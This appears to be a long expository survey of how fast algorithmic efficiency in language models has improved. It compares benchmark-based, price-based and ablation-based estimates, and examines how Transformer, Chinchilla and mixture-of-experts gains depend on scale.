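A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. If several models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their scores show how far apart the tests are in difficulty, so models that never took the same test can be compared. Ho and Denain's team estimated all the constants together from 1,324 scores of 179 models, leaving out any model with fewer than four scores. They set the zero of the scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI now maintains a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

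To turn capability into efficiency, they write

C = k ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can keep C the same while ln F falls by Δb/k. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

They estimated k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models in the same family share methods and data and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among models at the frontier, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency gain is then

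e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

a year. In capability terms, improved methods and data would add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, which is a little over half of the 0.55 units by which the best models have improved each year.

The result is very sensitive to k, and each family contributed only four models. Using k from the original LLaMA family alone gives a factor of 5, LLaMA 2 gives 4, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. A smaller k raises the estimate, just as a smaller data exponent does in the perplexity study. Ho and Denain's team could not explain LLaMA 3.1's low k and were suspicious of it, but had no strong reason to drop it. Their range is 1 to 50, though Epoch AI's later newsletter gives 2 to 50.

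Two other ways of estimating k show how much the result depends on separating the effect of compute from that of time. When the team fitted one line to the capability and compute of all models, without the release date, k rose to 0.22 and the efficiency gain at the frontier of capability was only 2.7× a year. When they used ordinary least squares with both compute and release date as predictors, the gain was 20× a year, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. The first estimate is lower because its k includes the effect of whatever else improved as compute budgets grew, much of which the second regression attributes to the passage of time.

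As a check, the team used the simple method that Scher later adopted. They divided the scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and fitted a line through the record-setting models in each. The resulting estimates ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 a year, with a median of 10. Moving the band from 1.3–1.6 to 1.4–1.7 reduced the estimate from 300 to 10. The team considers the simple method less reliable than their main estimate. Scher disagrees, because the main estimate takes k from just twelve models and the simple method uses many more. Both methods are short of data, but the simple one has the advantage of not assuming that k is the same for every developer.

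A single scale also doesn't correct for developers tuning models to well-known tests. Ho and Denain's team estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading companies had publicized and from ones they hadn't. The publicized benchmarks gave estimates 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large distortion, although a company may also train for kinds of problems that appear in both sets.

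### What falling prices measure

Companies rarely disclose training compute, but they publish their prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the price of running a benchmark by multiplying archived token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 by the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by Epoch AI. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Cottier and colleagues (2025) had reported that prices per token fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance.

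For each benchmark, Gundlach and his co-authors fitted the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂t,

where s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. The β₁ term accounts for better models costing more, so β₂ measures how the price of the same score changes. The main analysis leaves out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since few customers would choose it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and on a mock mathematics competition, prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. With all models included, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two. For a benchmark of software engineering tasks they had only 19 models, and the interval was wide enough to allow for no decline at all.

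Prices can fall because companies accept lower profits or because hardware gets cheaper. To reduce the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can offer such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After adjusting for the decline in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining price decline, about 3-fold a year, to algorithms. That figure is an average, and the rate varied widely with capability. Across all models, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

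The factor of 3 measures the efficiency of running models, which can improve while training becomes less efficient. The compute needed to produce a token depends on the number of parameters, but not on how much text the model was trained on. According to Hoffmann's scaling law with the corrected constants, a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters would match its loss if trained on about 2.6 times as many tokens. It would need half as much compute per token to run and 30% more compute to train. Developers can also lower the cost of running a model without changing how they train it, for example by storing its parameters less precisely. Distillation lowers it too, but someone must first train the larger model.

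### Reasoning models and the missing compute

A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers a problem. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024, after training it on examples of reasoning and with reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute would have produced the same improvement. They fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of earlier GPT models to their benchmark scores, and used it to calculate the compute needed to match o1's score. Dividing this by the compute of GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built on, gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Other comparisons, on two mathematics benchmarks and between two versions of Anthropic's Claude, gave gains between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of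 about 10.

That is a one-time gain from a single innovation, and it can't be read as a yearly rate unless innovations of this size keep coming. The gain also depends on the task. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they could compare, and little improvement on tests of fiction writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken.

Some of the gain comes from using more compute when the model runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without its "extended thinking" mode, and turning that mode on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg estimate that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because the two factors multiply, a total gain of 10 would mean roughly 3 from each.

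They assume that reasoning training added less than 20% to the training compute of these early models. There is no good basis for assuming this about later models. In his newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho writes that there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend. When benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training but the compute figures leave it out, efficiency looks too high. If a company used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, counting only pre-training would double the model's apparent efficiency. Scher believes that post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for nearly all his models, but he names Grok 4 as an exception. The omission may also matter for GPT-5, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

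### What insiders have said

Developers know how much compute their own models used, but the figures they have given are informal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave one in a 2025 essay that Steve Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Amodei says developers regularly find "compute multipliers", most of them around 1.2x, some around 2x and a few around 10x. He guessed that together they now raise training efficiency about fourfold a year.

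Amodei started from a rate of 1.68 times a year, which came from a 2020 paper by his team, and he thought progress had probably sped up since. The 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers implies the same rate. He added that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware, so his guess of 4 times a year may include more than better training methods. He also linked to another published estimate.

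The other figure comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Epoch AI lists it as a factor of 3 a year for post-training and notes that Anthropic calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it.

Ho's own best guess, from February 2026, is that efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This covers all training compute, including post-training. He writes that the guess could change from one day to the next. His main argument is that different ways of estimating progress all allow for rapid growth. He also calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year by comparing gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with GPT-3, which used the same amount of training compute but did much worse on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

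### Do the estimates corroborate one another?

| Source | Models or period | Performance measure | What it counts | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 perplexity study | 2012–2023 | Perplexity | Pre-training compute | About 3 (1.5–64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | Up to 2025 | 38 combined benchmarks | Training compute, mostly pre-training | 6 (2–50) |
| Same, least squares | Up to 2025 | Same | Same | 20 (7–40) |
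| Same, direct observation | Up to 2025 | Same | Same | 10 (2–400) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Training compute, mostly pre-training | 16 or 60; best guess 20 (2–200) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Individual benchmarks | Price of running a model | 5–10; about 3 after adjustments |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models | 2024–2025 | Science and mathematics tests | Reasoning training and longer thinking | About 10, once |
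| Amodei | 2025 | Not specified | Better methods, perhaps also hardware use | About 4 |
| Anthropic's policy | Undated | Not specified | Post-training | 3 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | As of February 2026 | General capability | All training compute | 10 (2–50) |

The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are statistical intervals, some show how much the result varied between methods, and others are one person's judgement. None of the estimates from data includes models released in 2026. Epoch AI's more recent posts, up to September 2026, mostly address other questions, such as whether AI tools are speeding up OpenAI's programmers.

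Byrnes, who says he is not an expert, argues that the figures don't support one another, even though several are close to 3 or 4. He compares the eight-month halving time with Amodei's 4 and the adjusted price figure of 3, which correspond to halving times of about 6 and 7½ months. He thinks the eight-month figure mostly reflects the growing advantage of the Transformer and of Chinchilla's rule as developers used more compute. He thinks the price figure is about right for the cost of running models and comes mainly from distilling ever-better large models into small ones, so its similarity to the eight-month figure would be a coincidence.

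He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and restore the rate to 60%, which they could reasonably call a 1.5-fold improvement. But an estimate of effective compute already counts the new chips as growth in physical compute, so also multiplying by 1.5 would exaggerate the total.

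Byrnes also finds the implied total implausible, because a factor of 4 a year over seven years comes to about 16,000. After a reader replied that Amodei had given 4 as the current rate, Byrnes changed his wording, but he still reads Amodei's description as implying a gain of at least 3,000 over that time. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, improvements to the core learning method have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate leaves out better data and techniques for handling long texts, so it doesn't contradict a higher total, but it suggests that much of that total comes from something other than better learning algorithms.

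As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Only the total reduction of 600-fold is measured, but Byrnes guesses that it combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software optimization and 8 from better data. Removing his figure for hardware leaves a 100-fold gain, or a factor of 1.9 a year. That is slower than almost every estimate in the table, although nanochat is tiny by current standards.

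The estimates also share data and authors. Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI, where three of the five Rosetta Stone authors work. Artificial Analysis supplied his scores and the prices for the price study, which also used Epoch AI's benchmark runs. Anson Ho worked on the perplexity study, the Rosetta Stone paper and the estimate for reasoning models, and then wrote the survey that compares them. A mistake in one dataset can therefore affect several results. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200 a year because the database had the wrong compute for a couple of models, an error he later corrected.

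The estimates still have some value despite these connections, because the perplexity and benchmark studies measure performance differently and the price study doesn't need training compute. All of them find that reaching a given level of performance now takes much less compute or money. But their estimates of how fast this has happened differ by more than a factor of ten. The figures that do match describe different things, so their agreement is little reason to trust 3 or 4 over 10.

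## Controlled experiments on individual innovations and on scale

The estimates so far measure the total gain without identifying the innovations that produced it. Comparing two models that differ in only one innovation isolates its effect, and repeating the comparison with larger models shows whether the gain changes with scale. In these experiments, most innovations have a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2. The large exception is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. However, the evidence for that growth comes from very small models, and the published totals depend on extrapolating it to much larger ones.

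### Compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts innovations by whether they need large amounts of compute to be useful. Compute-independent innovations give similar gains at every scale. Compute-dependent innovations do little at low compute, or make the model worse, but help a great deal at high compute.

Sanderson and colleagues first estimated gains from published results, mostly from the papers that introduced each innovation. For the Transformer, they used the original translation experiments. The best earlier English-to-French system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a Transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10^18, or 23 times less. A larger Transformer matched a group of older networks while using 52 times less compute. They therefore estimated the gain at 20 to 50 times and classed it as compute-dependent.

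They also classed mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent, with a gain of 7 to 11 times. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have many more parameters without needing more computation per token. The figure of 11 is the ratio of the chip-hours used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (30.8 million) to those used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 (2.8 million). It is a poor measure of the gain from mixture-of-experts alone, because the two models differed in many other ways and their developers used different chips.

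The compute-independent innovations had much smaller gains. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, and rotary position encoding, which marks each token's position in the text, each had a gain of about 1.7. In the newsletter article *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, suggests that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

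To test the classification, Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps per run. They divided 50,000 by the number of steps a modified model took to reach the unmodified model's final loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared how many steps each model took to reach the modified model's best loss.

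| Change to the model | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention reorganises how a chip moves data in and out of memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes without reducing the amount of arithmetic. Multi-query attention and sparse attention simplify how the Transformer relates tokens to one another, and Sanderson and colleagues expected both to be compute-dependent.

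These results only partly support the classification. The supposedly compute-independent innovations helped at both sizes, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, whereas a scale-invariant gain would have stayed the same. The supposedly compute-dependent ones did less harm in the larger model, but neither had a gain above 1 at either size. The gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model is also hard to reconcile with the definition of the gain. That model reached a loss of 3.42 with sparse attention and 3.54 without it, so the figure should be above 1.

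Training also stopped far short of the roughly 600,000 steps this kind of model normally takes, and some changes may speed up only the early part of training. More importantly, Sanderson and colleagues did not test the Transformer against an older network, and left out mixture of experts because it was impractical at this size. The evidence for the large gains therefore comes entirely from the published comparisons. Josephson acknowledges that the classifications are based on the experiments and a reading of the literature, not on tests at many scales.

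### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with an LSTM. They began with ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older alternative. They trained each version on 20 tokens of web text per parameter and tried at least three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

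| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalization | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
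| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

An activation function is the simple nonlinear step between a network's larger calculations, and a learning-rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing an innovation generally reported larger gains from it than later papers that used it as one benchmark among several. Their own experiments also showed smaller gains than the original papers reported.

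Even these modest gains depend on the settings. SGD performed very badly when each step used more than 128 passages. The gap was only 1.67 because Gundlach and colleagues followed a recent recipe that makes SGD work better with small batches. Their passages were also only 128 tokens long, and rotary encoding may help more with the long texts it was designed for.

Multiplying the individual gains together would overstate their total. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro Transformer", which resembles the original 2017 design, by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of their "Modern Transformer". The separate ablations imply a 3.55-fold gain from the Retro to the Modern version, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. From the LSTM to the Modern Transformer, the ablations imply a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach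 and colleagues suggest that an old component does worse in a modern network than it did among the components of its own time, so substituting it into the modern network makes its replacement look more important than it was historically.

The size of this discrepancy depends on how the combined gain is measured. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives a gain of 2.7 from the Retro to the Modern Transformer and 5.9 from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer. Both are below the multiplied figures, though 2.7 is fairly close to 3.55.

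Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature for innovations that were hard to test at this scale. They assumed that mixture of experts made training 2 times more efficient. They also cite a finding that an inefficient tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) raises training cost by 68%, but they left this out of their totals. They estimated that the innovations outside their ablations gave a combined gain of less than 10-fold. The ablated innovations also gave less than 10-fold. Multiplied together, these gains should have made small models less than 100 times more efficient, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated from published models.

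### Training the same designs at many sizes

To find out whether larger models had gained more, Gundlach and colleagues trained two Transformer designs, Modern and Retro, at sizes from 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and an LSTM at sizes from 1.6 to about 20 million. The LSTM had one layer, and most of its settings came from a strong 2017 recipe. All the models used the same web text and tokenizer.

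Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual optimum, so that no run would stop before it reached its most efficient point. At each level of compute, Gundlach and colleagues kept the lowest loss that any model of that design had reached. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, and fitted a power law to the rest:

| Design | Loss above 1.9 |
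|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 × C^−0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 × C^−0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^−0.067 |

The LSTM improves more slowly than the Modern Transformer as compute increases. The Modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4, so it more than triples within a range that the experiments covered directly.

Gundlach and colleagues consider the exponents of the two Transformers, 0.093 and 0.089, close enough to treat the gain between them as scale-invariant. They also found little difference in slope between Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW. But the small difference between the two exponents would matter over a long extrapolation. Taken at face value, the fitted curves give a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10^17 FLOP and about 2-fold at 10^22. Five years of minor improvements might therefore be somewhat more valuable at large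 scale than the total suggests, although rounding in the published constants makes this calculation rough.

Earlier evidence on slopes was mixed. Hestness and colleagues found the same slope for two kinds of recurrent network, but Droppo and Elibol (2021), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that Transformers improved more steeply than LSTMs on speech.

### Why different exponents produce a growing gain

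Suppose the loss above the minimum is A_L × C^−α_L for the LSTM and A_T × C^−α_T for the Transformer. An LSTM trained with compute C performs as well as a Transformer trained with C/f, where f is the gain. Setting the two losses equal gives

A_L × C^−α_L = A_T × (C/f)^−α_T.

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (A_L/A_T)^(1/α_T) × C^(1 − α_L/α_T).

The first factor is a constant, so the gain is proportional to C^(1 − α_L/α_T). With α_L = 0.067 and α_T = 0.093, the exponent is 0.28, and the gain roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute increases tenfold.

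C here is the compute of the LSTM. The calculation often starts instead from the Transformer's compute, K = C/f, because Transformers are what developers actually train. Substituting C = fK and solving again gives a gain proportional to

K^(α_T/α_L − 1),

which has a power of 0.39. The gain then grows about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. Both expressions describe the same two curves, but they give different gains if the same number is inserted for C and K. To obtain the published total at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, that budget has to be the Transformer's. Treating it as the LSTM's budget would lower the total from 3,360 to roughly 600.

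### Dividing compute between parameters and data

Some scale-dependent gains come from something other than a difference in exponents. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute (C) on larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, and they used this rule for Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the earlier error partly to small test models, to leaving out some parameters when counting model size, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

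Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training models. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for loss was correct and used it to calculate the loss of a model whose developer followed Kaplan's rule. They then calculated how much compute would be needed to reach the same loss if the budget were divided optimally. The gain is the ratio of the two budgets.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. With the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, this model has a size penalty of 0.09 and a data penalty of 0.43. An optimal split of the same budget would train about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens, which reduces the total penalty from 0.53 to 0.43. An optimally split budget of 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP would be enough to reach 0.53, so the optimal split reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

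The gain varies with the compute budget because the two rules differ more at some budgets than at others. The formula gives a gain of 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1 (no gain) at about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, where both rules give the same model, and about 18 at 10^24 FLOP. At very large budgets, the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues use the constants Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the same calculation gives a gain of about 2.4 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 3.7.

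### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the compute frontier for 2023, based on Epoch AI's trend for notable models. At that budget, their total is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360,

where the small difference comes from rounding. The switch from the LSTM to a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule contributes 352, and moving to Chinchilla's rule contributes 3.7. The remaining 2.6 is roughly the product of 1.3 for the newer Transformer components and the assumed 2 for mixture of experts. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, which its listing at the 2026 ICML conference still reports.

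They never trained a Transformer according to Kaplan's rule. They compared the LSTM with a Retro Transformer, using a compute budget divided well between model size and data. They then extrapolated the gain to a factor of about 1,300 and divided it by 3.7, their estimate for Chinchilla's rule, to get the Transformer's contribution. The estimate for Chinchilla's rule therefore affects the Transformer's contribution but not the total. If the rule contributed a factor of only 2.4, the Transformer's contribution would rise from 352 to about 550.

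Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the total to the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule. That is a share of the logarithm:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88.

Logarithms turn a product into a sum, so each innovation can have a share of the gain that doesn't depend on the order in which it arrived. But an innovation with a small logarithmic share can still save a lot of compute. Without the factor of 2.6 that makes up the other 12%, the total gain would be about 1,300, or more than 60% lower.

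The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 estimated by Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues give the period for that figure as 2012–2023, but it covers only 2014 to 2023. Extending its yearly rate back to 2012 would give about 200,000, or about 60 times the total. The comparison with 22,000 therefore makes sense only if the LSTM baseline represents the state of the art in 2014.

The baseline's architecture was available by 2012, but Gundlach and colleagues trained it with a modern optimizer, a tokenizer from GPT-2 and settings from 2017. The figure of 3,360 therefore excludes any progress in those areas between 2014 and 2017. Better data could also explain part of the 6.5-fold gap. In one large comparison, most of the common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in training efficiency, although the comparison's creators claimed a factor of 10 for their own dataset.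 A threefold gain from data and the 1.68-fold gain from tokenizers would together cover most of the gap if they multiplied fully.

### How far the result can be extrapolated

The largest models in these experiments used around 10^17 FLOP, so the Transformer curve has to extend by about five orders of magnitude to reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The LSTM needs about 1,300 times more compute to match the Retro Transformer, so its curve has to extend to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Nobody knows whether a one-layer LSTM would follow the same power law over such a range.

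Small errors in the exponents have large effects at that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% in either direction, which is like changing the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to about 0.060 or 0.074. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP equal to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes 22,000, so the 6.5-fold shortfall is weak evidence that any innovations are missing. Without that constraint, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is less realistic because it also changes the predicted losses at the scales they had measured.

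The statistical fit gives a much narrower interval, at most 0.001 either side of each exponent. That interval describes how well a line fits the results from one set-up. Gundlach and colleagues expect larger errors from the choice of training settings, the data and the assumed minimum loss, though they found that the minimum loss mattered relatively little within a plausible range.

The training settings could matter a great deal, especially for the LSTM. The 2017 recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it memorising a small dataset. On abundant web text, removing dropout lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that is equivalent to using about eight times more compute, which is as large as the Transformer's whole advantage at small scale. This error has been corrected, but Gundlach and colleagues found very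 little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. They say that a thorough search for better settings at every size could reduce the gap or even change its slope.

They did try hard to treat the designs equally. For each design, they used short runs to test eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, then fitted a rule for choosing the learning rate as the model grew. Their Transformer exponent is also close to the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group obtained with the same tokenizer and slightly different data, but the LSTM exponent has no comparable independent check.

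The number of layers is another possible problem. Gundlach and colleagues made their Transformers deeper as they made them wider, but they gave every LSTM in the main comparison a single layer. They also tested two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent. A single layer is therefore a reasonable baseline for small models, but we can't tell from these tests whether it would still be best at 10^25 FLOP.

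The result also doesn't mean that recurrent networks inevitably scale badly. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modern redesign, reaches a lower loss than Transformers at the same training compute. xLSTM isn't a fair baseline for 2014, since it includes later ideas, but its performance suggests that the poor slope comes from the old LSTM and how people trained it rather than from reading text one token at a time.

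All these experiments used one dataset, so they can't measure gains from better data or show how data affects the exponents. They also measured only loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considers whether better methods make capability scores rise faster with compute, which would be equivalent to a steeper slope. Testing this requires comparing capability gains at several fixed compute budgets, but there were too few suitable models at different scales.

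Nobody appears to have compared LSTMs and Transformers again using much larger models. Scaling studies in 2026 have instead focused on mixture of experts, which is relevant to another of Gundlach and colleagues' assumptions.

### Does mixture of experts also gain with scale?

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant gain of 2. They chose this figure because several papers had found gains of about 2 or less, and a paper that reported 3 had not compared models at optimally divided budgets. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, objects that newer experiments show a larger gain that grows with compute.

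The most detailed of these experiments come from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models, with up to 28 billion parameters. They compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. At each compute budget, from about 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, they chose the model size, amount of data and training settings using rules from preliminary experiments.

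They found that the gain increased as the model used a smaller fraction of its experts for each token. Their fitted formula can be written as

gain = Â^(1.23 − 0.076 log₁₀ C + g).

Â is the fraction of experts in use, slightly adjusted so that the benefit levels off when the fraction is very small. The term g depends on how finely the designer divides the experts. Because Â is less than 1, a more negative power gives a larger gain, and the power becomes more negative as C increases.

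For a design that uses 3.1% of its finely divided experts, the formula gives a gain of 2.9 at 10^18 FLOP, 5.1 at 3 × 10^20 and 7.2 at 10^22. The gain grows by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, much more slowly than the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. For a less extreme design, which has larger experts and uses 7.8% of them, the gain is 1.8 at 10^18 FLOP and 2.5 at 10^20. The older estimate of about 2 may therefore be reasonable for older designs.

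Tian and colleagues tested the formula's prediction for larger budgets with a mixture-of-experts model that had 17.5 billion parameters in total but used only 0.85 billion for each token. They trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks, using about a seventh of the compute. This test is much more direct than the LSTM extrapolation, but it compares only one pair of models.

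Other studies agree more on the direction of the effect than on its size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the advantage grew with model size and training budget. Forethought takes a gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP from their work, whereas the formula by Tian and colleagues gives a gain of between 4 and 5 for the sparser design at that budget. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that using a smaller fraction of the experts lowered the achievable loss at all five budgets tested. This supports the claim that sparser designs are more efficient, but not necessarily that their advantage grows with budget.

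However, researchers in 2022 found that the benefits of mixture-of-experts models shrank as the models grew, according to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026). But they had kept the dataset fixed, and later experiments that varied the amount of data and the size of the experts reversed the conclusion. The review also cites a sharp decline in the benefit of adding experts beyond 256. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) uses theory to identify when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. In those cases, the gain would stay the same at every scale.

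The formula from Tian and colleagues gives a gain of about 7.4 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. If they are right, replacing the 2 with 7.4 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 12,500, less than a factor of two below 22,000. Progress would then depend more on scale, with scale-dependent innovations accounting for about 97% of the logarithm of the total. It would also be less concentrated in the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, whose combined share would fall from 88% to 76%.

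Gundlach and colleagues reply that the better recipes for scaling the number of experts fall outside the period they study. That is a fair reason to leave the gain of 7.4 out of a total for 2023, but an account of later progress should include it. The comparison also counts only arithmetic operations. As Sanderson and colleagues point out, a mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory for all its experts and fast connections between chips, so the saving in money can be smaller than the saving in FLOP.

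Innovations can also lose value with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps when compute is limited but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. Forethought thinks the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems probably grows with scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes. It acknowledges that no experiment has measured how this gain changes with compute.

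Large gains tend to favour large models, perhaps partly because of what researchers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress depended on scale, but suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were increasing compute. If compute had been limited over the long term, they might have put more effort into methods that improve small training runs. The experiments can't rule this out, because they mostly test innovations that developers of large models went on to adopt.

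## How the baseline and the compute level change the measured rate

Loss falls more steeply with compute for Transformers than for LSTMs, so the Transformer's gain depends on how much compute a developer uses. An analyst can therefore get several correct yearly rates of progress from the same history, depending on which older method they compare against and at what compute level.

### One series of models, three baselines

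Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all have the same design, with no new discoveries along the way. Only the compute used to train them changes, growing by a constant factor each year.

Measured against an LSTM, efficiency in this series rises by about 63% a year. On the fitted curves, the gain over an LSTM is proportional to the Transformer's compute to the power of 0.39, so a rise of 63% corresponds to budgets that grow about 3.5-fold a year:

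3.5^0.39 ≈ 1.63.

If budgets only doubled each year, the rate would be 31%. If they stayed constant, it would be zero.

The rate is 0% when measured against a dense Transformer, however fast compute budgets grow, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts halves the compute needed at every scale. The first and last models in the series therefore both have a gain of 2. This rate and the higher one measured against an LSTM are both valid. Matching the newest model with an LSTM would take a larger multiple of that model's compute every year, but the growing multiple doesn't benefit a developer who already trains these Transformers.

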